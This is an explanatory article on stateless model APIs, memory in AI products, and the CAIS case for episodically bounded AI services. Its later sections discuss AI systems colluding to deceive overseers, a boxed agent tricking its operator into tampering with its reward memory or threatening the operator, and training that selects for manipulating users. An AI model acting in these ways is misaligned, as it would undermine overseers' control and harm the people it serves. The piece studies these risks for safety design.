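# Stateless API calls versus persistent state and memory in deployed AI models

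## What it means for a model call to keep no state

A large language model takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. Most companies that build on such models send text to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic through an application programming interface (API), and the provider runs the model and sends text back. Each exchange is one call. In the early commercial APIs, a call left nothing behind for the next one, so every request began from the same starting point. Engineers describe such a call as stateless, where "state" means anything a system keeps that can change what it does later.

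Products have since moved away from that design. Chat assistants keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next. In an agent, software runs a model in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents work for hours or days and later return to files they saved. The change matters to AI safety because of an older idea about how advanced AI might stay manageable. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future with many task-limited AI services instead of one lasting agent, and a stateless call looks much like one of these services. How close the likeness is depends on what a stateless call rules out, which is less than the word "stateless" suggests.

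### One call

A model's knowledge sits in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that ordinary use leaves alone. When a request arrives, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). From the weights and those tokens the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling step picks one at random according to those probabilities. The server adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends or hits a length limit. For a request x and an answer y of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

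π(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model call is usually written as y ~ π(· | x), which means that the answer y is a random draw from the distribution π that the model assigns to all possible answers, given x. "Stateless" means only that nothing to the right of the bar refers to an earlier call. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, under the heading "LLMs are Memory-less Functions", that the parameters stay the same, so a user who wants to carry something forward has to write it into the next prompt. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model's intermediate results as a kind of implicit memory, which the system typically discards when the computation finishes.

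The x in this formula is everything in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and not just what the user typed. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the developer's standing instructions, every message so far, images, documents, tool definitions and the answer being written. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching also shows a hidden message from OpenAI at the start. Anthropic's current Claude models accept up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

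This definition needs one qualification, because commercial APIs can give different answers to the same request even when the sampling step always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. An answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other requests the server is handling, but it does not depend on their content, which is what matters for whether one task can influence another.

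### A chat in three requests

A chatbot can refer back to an earlier remark even though the model keeps no state between calls. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a page for developers, uses a knock-knock joke to explain how.

The application's first request holds a single message, labelled as the user's: "knock knock." The model returns "Who's there?" and the call ends. The user then types "Orange." If the application sent only that word, the model would receive it without the joke it belongs to. So the second request holds three messages: "knock knock.", then "Who's there?" labelled as the assistant's, then "Orange." The model returns "Orange who?" When the user types the punchline, the application sends a third request with five messages: "knock knock.", "Who's there?", "Orange.", "Orange who?" and "Orange you glad to see me?" The model can reply with a groan because the request contains the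 whole joke.

The application provided the continuity by keeping the transcript and sending all of it with each call. A series of related calls that share a history in this way is a session. The model processed three separate calls, the last of which contained a longer text.

The transcript therefore may not be an accurate record of the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves, and the model has no record to check them against. Both companies do protect the model's intermediate reasoning. Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to it, and OpenAI can encrypt it before giving it to the application to store and return. Even with these protections, the application keeps the state between calls and sends it with the next one.

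Resending the whole conversation with each request costs money. In Anthropic's example, the greeting "Hello, Claude" uses 12 input tokens, and the next request, which contains the greeting, the reply and a new question, uses 30. If each turn adds k tokens, request number n contains about nk tokens, and the total over n requests is about kn(n + 1)/2. In a chat of fifty turns at 200 tokens a turn, the last request contains about 10,000 tokens, and the application sends about 255,000 in total.

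### The key-value cache

Providers reduce this computation by saving some of the model's intermediate results. For each token, every layer of the model computes a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which is what the token contributes if it is relevant. Both depend only on the token and the text before it. When two requests begin with the same text, the keys and values for that text are therefore the same, and the server can reuse them from a store called the key-value cache.

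The match has to be exact from the first token onward, so a changed timestamp at the top of a prompt prevents it. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary rate to write text to the cache and a tenth of that ordinary rate to read it back, so ten requests with the same opening cost 2.15 units for that opening instead of 10. The model still works from the full text, and cached tokens still take up room in the context window. OpenAI states that caching does not change how the model generates its output. In the notation above, caching changes neither x nor π.

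*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) classes key-value caches as short-term memory that exists only within a single session. But OpenAI may hold cached data for up to 24 hours, and a later request from the same organisation can reuse it if the opening matches. Reusing the cache gives the model no information about earlier requests, but it makes the response faster, which an observer can measure. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues (2025) used such timing differences to infer an unpublished detail of the design of one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also warns that someone could submit guesses and watch for cache hits to learn whether matching text had been sent before.

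### Where the past gets in

An application can save something from one conversation and add it to a request in another. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, a study of safety in agents with memory, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) write this as y ~ π(· | x, r), where x is the present input and r is the retrieved material. The contents of r depend on the design of the memory, on x, and on the system's past interactions. Their stateless baseline, NullMemory, is the same model with r left empty.

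The same π appears in both formulas. No weight has changed, and r reaches the model as more text in the context window, so the provider could still truthfully describe the call as stateless. The system around the model, however, does keep state. Al-Tawaha and colleagues imagine an office assistant at a medical practice that stores notes, over several months, on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's cardiac history. When a second patient with diabetes asks about medication, the assistant retrieves the first patient's records because they match the question, and includes details from them in its reply. This happens without an attacker and without any single memory operation failing.

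This makes "Does the model remember?" a poor question. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking instead where a piece of information sits and under what policy the product reuses it. It rejects both popular answers, that a chatbot learns from every chat and that it remembers nothing. It lists three layers: weights, context and product-level stores. It helps to divide the stores by who holds them and to add the world outside the product, giving five places to look.

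The weights hold a "frozen, lossy compression of the training data". A conversation changes the weights only if someone trains the model on it, and OpenAI says it does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Information is hard to remove once it is in the weights. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep state, observes that nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way they would delete a row from a database.

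The context window is the opposite case, since its contents last for one call.

The application's database stored the knock-knock transcript, and it may also hold user profiles and searchable documents. Anthropic's lesson for newcomers gives a simple example of a memory feature built on such a database: a user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes a note, and on Thursday the software inserts that note into a new conversation before the user's first message.

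The provider can instead store the transcript under an identifier, so the application sends only the newest message. This spares the developer some work, but the model still has to receive the earlier text, and OpenAI still bills for it.

The last of the five is the outside world, which includes files, code, calendars and web pages. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps a file of notes from earlier sessions on things like build commands and mistakes to avoid, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it into the next session's context. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe how this could go wrong. An agent writes a script to check whether a service is running, then leaves itself a note on the procedure. In a later session, it follows the note and exposes login credentials. Any agent that can write to a place it will later read from has this kind of memory, even if nobody meant to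 build one. It is probably the easiest of the five to overlook, because switching off a product's memory feature may not affect it.

### Stateless, unlogged, free of carry-over

People use "stateless" for three properties that do not always occur together in practice. The first is a stateless interface, where the request format requires the caller to send everything the model needs. The second is that the provider keeps no logs. The third is the absence of carry-over across the whole system, which means that nothing a person or program kept from one task influences a later one.

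A stateless call can leave logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring records for up to 30 days, separately from any data its features need to store. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports a 30-day retention rule at Anthropic for business use of two of its most capable models. Such logs do not enter the next prompt, but they may affect how the provider treats a customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, and describes an automated system for connecting them. A monitor of this kind carries information between calls even when the model starts afresh on each one.

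It is just as easy to build a system that carries information between conversations while the provider keeps no logs. A hospital whose contract forbids the provider to retain anything can store every conversation in its own database and include extracts in later requests. An interface can also hold state without carrying anything between tasks. Anthropic is testing message threads that store a conversation on its servers, expire five minutes after the last request and disappear within an hour of their last use. If a developer opens a new thread for each task, the threads pass nothing from one task to the next.

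In their survey, Ding and colleagues classify an agent as episodic if it carries no state from one request to the next, even if it runs without pause. An agent that runs only once a day is not episodic if it acts on state it kept from earlier runs.

### The three parts of episodic boundedness

*AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that delivers bounded results for some task "using bounded resources in bounded time". This definition limits the system's scope and its time and resources. A reset after each task adds a third limit. Ding and colleagues describe an "episodic contract" under which an agent takes a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and then discards what it gathered. An episode is one task from start to finish, whether it takes a single call or a thousand. This appeals to designers because the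 safety argument only has to cover the current episode. If the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised, the agent's past is irrelevant.

A system is episodically bounded when it has limited scope, limited time and resources, and no carry-over to the next task. Each condition has its own test. For scope, one asks what the system may attempt and which tools and permissions it has. For time and resources, one asks what stops the system and when. For carry-over, one can run the same task after two different histories and see whether the distribution of answers changes.

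The context window and a cap on output tokens limit the length of a single stateless call with no tools, and the model receives no history unless the caller supplies it. The call does not limit the scope of the task, however. The same interface accepts requests to translate a menu and to plan a company's next five years, so any restriction on scope has to come from the application that composes the request.

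These guarantees apply to each call, not to a system built from calls. Ten thousand stateless calls in a loop, each passing a summary to the next, can run for as long as the operator allows and retain whatever history the summaries include. A system can also fail one test and pass the others. The medical assistant had a narrow job and could answer each question in seconds, but it still carried one patient's history into another patient's reply. A coding agent that erases its workspace when it finishes, and has changed nothing elsewhere, may carry nothing over even though it worked for three days with a company's credentials.

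## The case for bounded episodes in Comprehensive AI Services, 2016–2020

Before 2019, writers on AI risk mostly pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and acts over years to achieve its goals for the world. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known account of this view. Eric Drexler thought this view left out most of the ways to build capable AI. He circulated his objections as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published them together as *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019.

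Drexler's main claim is that developers can automate AI research step by step, and that this would produce a growing stock of services, including services that build new services. This stock, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), could eventually do everything people hope to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI). If he is right, people could have those benefits without building a risky agent.

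The forty sections overlap, and none is devoted to memory or episodes, so the case for bounded episodes is spread across several of them. The arguments rely on different limits, so a system that has lost one limit may still be protected by another.

### Broad knowledge, small task

Drexler's standard example is machine translation, which he describes as "a bounded, episodic, sequence-to-sequence task". The task ends when the system outputs the translation. He emphasizes how much a very good translator would have to know. Knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would all help, and a system that knew more about them than any person would translate better still, but it would have no task besides translating. Google's researchers had already found signs of knowledge that went beyond any one language. In a network they trained on 12 language pairs, sentences with the same meaning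 had similar internal representations across languages.

The argument for bounded episodes depends on tasks having a limited scope and a definite end, but it does not require a system to discard its memory between tasks. For example, a translation system that kept a client's glossary from one document to the next would still only translate.

Drexler describes a translator as a function from one string of text to another. A system of this form could still plan, as could a model behind a stateless call, so in his account the limit comes from development. Developers optimise a system for quality and low cost, which removes whatever does not help with the task. Optimised components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". That may well hold for a system trained only to translate, but it is less reassuring about a model trained to be good at everything and then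 used to translate, because planning was part of what that model was trained to do.

### Goals that end with the task

Bostrom argued that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, becoming smarter and acquiring resources. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. Drexler remembers Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, making the point with chess around 1990. A machine whose only aim is to play the best possible chess could still benefit from turning all the matter within reach into chess-playing hardware.

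Drexler answers with another of Bostrom's theses, that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. A very intelligent system can therefore have a small goal that it soon finishes. Bostrom's own argument was about agents whose final goals "concern the future". Google's translator has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and making it more intelligent would not give it one. Suppose a system could put effort c into gaining power during a task, and that power would be worth b, but only after the task is over. A system whose goal covers the whole future weighs b against c and may go ahead, but one whose goal ends with the task has no reason to, because the power would come too late to help.

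Bounded episodes limit the period over which results count for the system, not what it can remember. A system could remember every task it had ever done and still have no reason to prepare for the next one. Conversely, a system with a goal about the distant future keeps that goal even if someone wipes its notes, and it might use a single answer to influence events years later.

Minsky's example also shows why a time limit is not enough. A game of chess has an end, but a player with unlimited means could seize hardware early in the game and use it before the last move. Resources therefore have to be limited as well as time. A longer task leaves more room to benefit from seizing resources, so there is some opportunity in a task that takes three days but almost none in translating one sentence.

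### Work in one place, learning in another

People learn as they work. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug. She could still solve problems, and her colleagues would still call her intelligent. Software developers routinely separate working from learning, since each released version of an AI system can run without changing.

Drexler's most direct remark about memory is that developers can have a "clean separation of episodic task performance from cumulative learning" because physical memory has a distinct role in digital systems. They choose where a running system may write and what survives the end of a task. One of the controls he lists is checkpoint and restart, in which the developer saves a system's state and later returns to it, discarding everything since. Such controls also work on groups of systems, because a component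 cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages.

This argument concerns only the information carried over from one task to the next, so it would apply equally to a task that lasted a month. But it depends on how completely the developer has listed the places where information can persist, including those outside the product.

Drexler assigns the learning to the developer and uses self-driving cars as his example. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and pooling their experience. N cars collect a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need. If each car drives for an hour a day, 100,000 cars collect in a day what a single car would take 274 years to collect. The cost of training per car also falls to 1/N, and the developer can test each new version before release. If the developer promptly corrects every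 new error, a given car's chance of being the one to run into that error is at most 1/N.

In Drexler's account, a single copy can forget because learning pooled across copies is better anyway, so safety does not require giving up experience. This reason is weaker when what one copy learns does not help the others. If a shipping firm files its invoices by vessel, its office assistant needs that fact every day, but the rest of the fleet has no use for it.

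In this scheme, deployed cars send data from their past tasks to the developer, who can use as much of it as they want in the next version. Within a version, nothing carries over from one task to the next, so someone can test each change before any car drives with it.

### Systems that cannot keep a bargain

Drexler wanted to use superintelligent question-answering systems to check one another's work. The usual objection was that the system proposing a plan and the systems criticising it might collude to deceive the people asking. Drexler began his reply by arguing that collusion is easier among a few similar actors who make decisions repeatedly, can see what the others did, and all know that these conditions hold. It is also easier when a few defectors cannot make it fail.

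He argues that good engineering tends to produce the opposite conditions. To get reliable answers, developers would use many different systems, including critics that look for faults in proposals. They would also apply "fixed (hence memory-free)" copies to one problem after another, which yields a series of "history-blind, single-move decisions".

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory, shows why it matters whether an AI system can see its history. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who meet only once have no selfish reason to cooperate, but players who meet repeatedly can punish earlier betrayals, which can make cooperation worthwhile. A copy of an AI system that starts afresh on every problem cannot respond to past behavior in this way, so it cannot reward a critic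 that kept quiet last time or build up a private code over many exchanges.

Here the main safeguard against collusion is that systems carry no memory from one task to the next. Limiting what each system knows about its present situation also helps. Short tasks alone would not be enough, since fast systems with a shared memory could collude across thousands of them.

AI systems can also coordinate without a shared history. Two copies of the same model may give matching answers without communicating, because they are the same. Drexler discusses an extreme version of this in a footnote, where nearly isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and reason their way to the same conspiracy. He replies that systems that capable would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including adversarial judges, and would see that collusion was risky. This reply depends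 on the systems actually being diverse. If a company uses one model as proposer, critic and judge, the copies may fail together even if none of them has access to history. Recent evidence about how behaviour spreads between instances is relevant to this possibility.

### Agents and coordinators inside CAIS

Drexler's proposal allows some components to retain state. CAIS includes the service of developing "stable, task-oriented AI agents", and self-driving cars are among his examples of agents. "Stable" distinguishes them from agents that keep transforming themselves, and a stable agent can keep records. He also expects complex services to consist of simpler ones, with some providers "aggregating and coordinating other service providers". A chemical company, for example, needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These functions need little from one another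 from day to day, but a service that coordinates them has to keep track of its requests to each and the results. Other services on his list monitor deployed systems and assess user feedback, which would be hard to do without storage.

Retention is therefore one setting among several in CAIS, along with the information a component receives, the computing power it gets and whether it can change. Drexler does not claim that any one of these controls is necessary or sufficient. He leaves the AI community to decide which to apply, and how strictly, as it gains experience.

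Drexler also warns that closely coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that people will build adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making as much money as possible.

### Ngo on tasks that do not divide

After several conversations with Drexler, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo accepted much of this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent, but he had doubts about what would follow. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

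Ngo's example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which had formed through conversations and reading, drew on much else that he knew, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another did the writing. Although Ngo does not put it this way, the example is partly about retaining state over time, because the work depended on a rich state that had built up over months in a form nobody could have specified in advance.

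Ngo claimed that modules with roles people can specify, or even understand, will lose to modules that training shapes freely. He did not object to modules as such. Drexler gives two examples of the benefits of dividing work among specialists. Companies do this already, and achieve things that no individual could. He also describes a translation network in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to several of thousands of small "experts". This second example seems to support Ngo more than Drexler, because the experts came to specialise during training without anyone assigning them roles.

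Ngo also expected a single system that learns new tasks as quickly as people do to be more efficient than many systems that need retraining. He thought the single system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

Ngo's objection about oversight is the most relevant to episodes. Something has to combine the services for new and complex tasks, and Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor a plan. Drexler replies that the overseer's work can also be divided, because consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources and checking quality are each limited in scope and duration. Ngo foresaw this answer and thought the disagreement would then be about whether a divided overseer could compete.

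Dividing a two-year project into short steps does not make it bounded, because the plan has to persist from one step to the next, as it does in a loop of stateless calls. Whether this is safe depends on who can read and change the plan between steps, and Comprehensive AI Services leaves that to the designer.

Finally, Ngo expected companies to remove people from decision-making. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive, and the combined system may end up with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threat models. In his report, Drexler argues that the pressure to remove people is weaker than it looks. Speed matters most in tactical decisions, while quality matters more in strategic ones,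 and a system that can make an excellent decision can just as well suggest it to a person. He also expects senior people to keep their authority because they will want to.

### Gwern on tools that become agents

An older objection concerns "tool AI", proposed by Holden Karnofsky, who later led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay online by 2017, that such tools will lose to agents for two reasons.

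One is economic. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/h. For example, if a trading system spends half its time waiting for a human supervisor, faster AI can at most double its speed. Customers also want results more than advice, just as travelers want to reach their destination more than they want directions.

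Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A learner that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult outside resources, such as long-term memory, will do better than one that cannot make these choices. He cites AlphaGo, which began by predicting the moves of human Go players and became superhuman only after playing against itself. He adds a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can decline to act, so with enough data to learn when action helps, it can match the tool where action is useless and beat it elsewhere.

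The economic argument is a serious problem for any proposal that requires a person to step in before an AI's answer leads to action. It is less serious for Drexler, whose services may include agents. He claims that an open-ended, self-transforming agent adds nothing compelling to a full range of services, some of which act. Gwern's reading list instead describes CAIS as the view that narrow tools will win economically.

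Much of Gwern's argument from intelligence is compatible with bounded episodes. Many of his examples are choices within a single computation, such as which part of an image to look at again, or choices that developers' software makes during training. The external memories he describes are like a database that the network builds from scratch for each problem. All of these would still work if the system were reset at the end of each task. Drexler cites some of the same research, including work in which one network designs another, as evidence that AI development can proceed through separate services. Gwern's argument counts against bounded episodes only where a system gains from acting on the world over a long period and remembering what happened. Many valuable jobs reward that kind of experience, and Drexler's answer, that the developer can pool what copies learn, covers only the part that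 other copies can use.

Later discussion moved the two sides closer on one point, that building safe AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build. The post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying of worries about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated", and argues that anyone who has built safe AI from tool-like parts could probably build a dangerous agent by the same methods. Drexler had conceded much the same in 2019, when he wrote that advanced services would lower the barriers to building AGI.

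### A boxed agent that counts only today's reward

Drexler's argument about goals that end with the task is informal. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter formalized a related idea mathematically in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They designed a theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), and looked for conditions under which it would have no use for power in the outside world. "Myopic" means that the agent counts only near-term reward.

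BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. Episodes also have a time limit. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again.

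An episode has m steps, numbered from 0 to m − 1. At step j of episode i, the agent chooses its actions to maximise

V = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) | everything that has happened so far ]

where r(i, j) is the reward at that step and E is the expected value according to the agent's model of the world. The sum stops at the end of the episode. While the door is shut, the agent cannot affect the outside world. Once the door is open, the operator might carry out some plan on its behalf, but all the rewards it counts have already arrived. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it.

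BoMAI remembers every past episode. It starts with a large set of possible models of the world, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities after every observation. At the start of each episode, it adopts the most probable model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. The mentor's share of episodes shrinks towards zero, and Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

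BoMAI thus carries over all its knowledge from one episode to the next, but none of its reward. Drexler's argument against collusion instead relies on systems that may have any goal but bring no history to their decisions. A designer who asks whether a system "resets" after each task should find out which kind of reset is meant.

Cohen and colleagues identified a gap in their informal argument. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and the agent might come to treat the stored number, rather than the number the operator typed, as its reward. It could then try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both interpretations of the reward fit the evidence equally well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee a well-behaved agent.

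Their solution is to give a lower prior probability to models of the world that need more memory during an episode. Each model is a program with a limited amount of working memory, ℓ cells, for predicting what happens during an episode. Between episodes, its memory is unlimited. The model's prior probability is proportional to β to the power ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight, other things being equal. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward has to simulate the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than simulating one room. The agent would therefore come to prefer models in which the outside world doesn't change until the door opens.

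The result depends on two main assumptions. The "prior support" assumption is that the true description of the world, and of the mentor's behaviour, is among those the agent considers. This makes the set of models enormous and the algorithm impractical, since it would have to simulate the entire world many times. The "space requirements" assumption is that any sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. If both hold and nobody has tampered with the computer, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

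The evidence for the second assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at better-than-median programs on a public leaderboard of game-like tasks and found that these programs used more memory in larger environments. They present this as a proof of concept. The theorem also doesn't specify how long "eventually" takes. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an extended version of the work, keeps the sealed room and again presents the result as holding in the limit.

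Even if the box works, problems remain inside the room. The agent has a reason to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. It might also demand reward by threatening the operator with harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would be ineffective, because the operator could defeat it by leaving the room and doing nothing.

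Isolating the agent in a room is probably the hardest condition for deployed systems to meet. An agent with a web browser can affect the outside world during the episode, and the outside world can affect its reward before the episode ends. Counting reward over only one episode does not make an agent unambitious if it can gain useful power within that episode.

### When training looks further ahead than the learner

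Cohen and colleagues could define an agent that cares only about the current episode, but developers have to train one, and training may not produce what they intended. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how this can go wrong.

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news service may score a recommendation algorithm on how well it predicts what users click. The algorithm can improve its score by predicting better or by changing users so that they become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the algorithm does not act on it. They asked whether changing the training method, but not the scoring method, could lead the algorithm to act on a hidden incentive.

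They built two very simple tests. In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so guessing zero for each minimizes the expected loss at the current step. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the current expected loss but makes the next step's numbers easier to predict.

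The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action. The rewards are these:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting always raises the present step's reward by half a point but lowers the next step's by a full point. Always defecting averages −1/2 per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to value only the present reward, which in effect makes every step its own episode. A truly short-sighted learner should defect, so frequent cooperation is a sign that effects on later steps are shaping its behaviour.

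With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, and more frequent replacement made failure more likely. The method copied cooperators because their own earlier cooperation had raised their scores by the time it compared them, even though no individual learner had begun to look ahead.

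Surprisingly, this happened even when the interval was a single step, too short for the selection process to register any delayed benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was picking up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step earlier and is therefore collecting the benefit now. To check this, they tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, without any selection between learners. Because the learner mostly repeated its last action, it usually cooperated just after cooperating, which made cooperation look better than it was. Defection looked worse than it was for the same reason. In three of five runs the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although it valued only the present reward.

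These results bear on Drexler's plan to keep learning at the developer, because comparing versions and keeping the best is also a form of selection. Even if each copy of a service forgets every task, a developer that keeps the versions that bring in the most business over a year may still select for behaviour that makes customers more dependent from one task to the next. The running service would need no memory for this, since the tendency is stored in its weights and the effects on customers persist between tasks. Krueger and colleagues worked with toy learners, so the strength of the effect in commercial systems is an open question. Drexler also warned of a related problem, that optimising an adviser for results favours manipulating the client's decisions.

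Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run several learners in as many copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice now leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours such sacrifices. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a small population of ten learners with replacement at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

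Another experiment simulated a news service. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often, so some drift was certain from the start. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually narrowed to a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity to cause it. Context swapping did not work in this experiment. It also assumes that the copies of the environment do not influence one another, but the customers of a real news service talk to each other.

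## Model APIs that forget and applications that remember, 2020–2023

In June 2020, OpenAI opened an API to GPT-3, then its largest language model. A request contained a text prompt, and the response contained a completion, the model's continuation of that text. OpenAI (2020) described this interface as "text in, text out" in *OpenAI API*.

Each prompt had to include all the instructions and examples the model needed for the task. A developer who wanted translations could write a few English sentences with their French versions, add one more English sentence and let the model continue the pattern. The developer had to send the examples again with each new sentence. Anyone who wanted a more lasting improvement could train the model on a dataset beforehand, which kept learning separate from working, roughly as Drexler had described.

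A call to GPT-3 closely resembled a CAIS service in that its output was limited and nothing carried over to the next call, but its scope was much broader. Most AI systems "are designed for one use-case", but OpenAI advertised that people could try the API on virtually any task in English, and the same weights would translate text for one caller and write spam for another.

At first OpenAI did some of the narrowing itself. It reviewed each application before launch, and one question was how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered applications that turn any prompt into large amounts of text "especially susceptible to misuse", and it listed constraints that could make them safer, including limits on topic and on input and output length, and a human in the loop. Much of that list seems consistent with Drexler's ideas, although OpenAI was worried about misuse by people and not about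 the aims of the system. In March 2023 OpenAI dropped the review, saying that better automated monitoring had made this possible. After that, developers mostly decided the scope of the services they built on GPT.

Drexler returned to his report in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He thought his abstract model of AI development "fits today's reality quite well", even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. That seems fair as a description of how companies were selling AI in 2023. But his argument against collusion depends on having many different systems, and many apparently separate services were now calling the same few models.

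### The chat format

In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced the interface that became known as Chat Completions. The developer sent a list of messages, each labelled with its author, instead of one block of text, and received one more message. OpenAI's servers still turned the list into a single sequence of tokens before the model processed it, so the change was smaller than it looked. The application kept the history and resent it with each request.

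The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI API: Responses vs. Chat Completions* (2025), called this bookkeeping an oddity of the interface. Even so, Chat Completions accounted for 97 per cent of API use of GPT models by July 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. So many other companies copied the format that Willison called it an ad-hoc standard. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* now recommends a newer interface for new projects, but Chat Completions still works, and OpenAI was adding new models to it as of September 2026.

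Many users of chat products did not realise that each new chat started with no memory of earlier ones. Willison heard from some who had wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" it for later conversations.

### What it cost to resend the history

If the history grows by 500 tokens with every request, the earlier formula, kn(n + 1)/2, gives 500 × 210 = 105,000 input tokens over 20 requests, although the conversation itself is only 10,000 tokens long. At the March 2023 price of $0.002 per thousand tokens, that input costs 21 cents. The earlier GPT-3.5 models cost ten times as much, so the same input would have cost $2.10. A conversation twice as long needs 410,000 input tokens, nearly four times as many.

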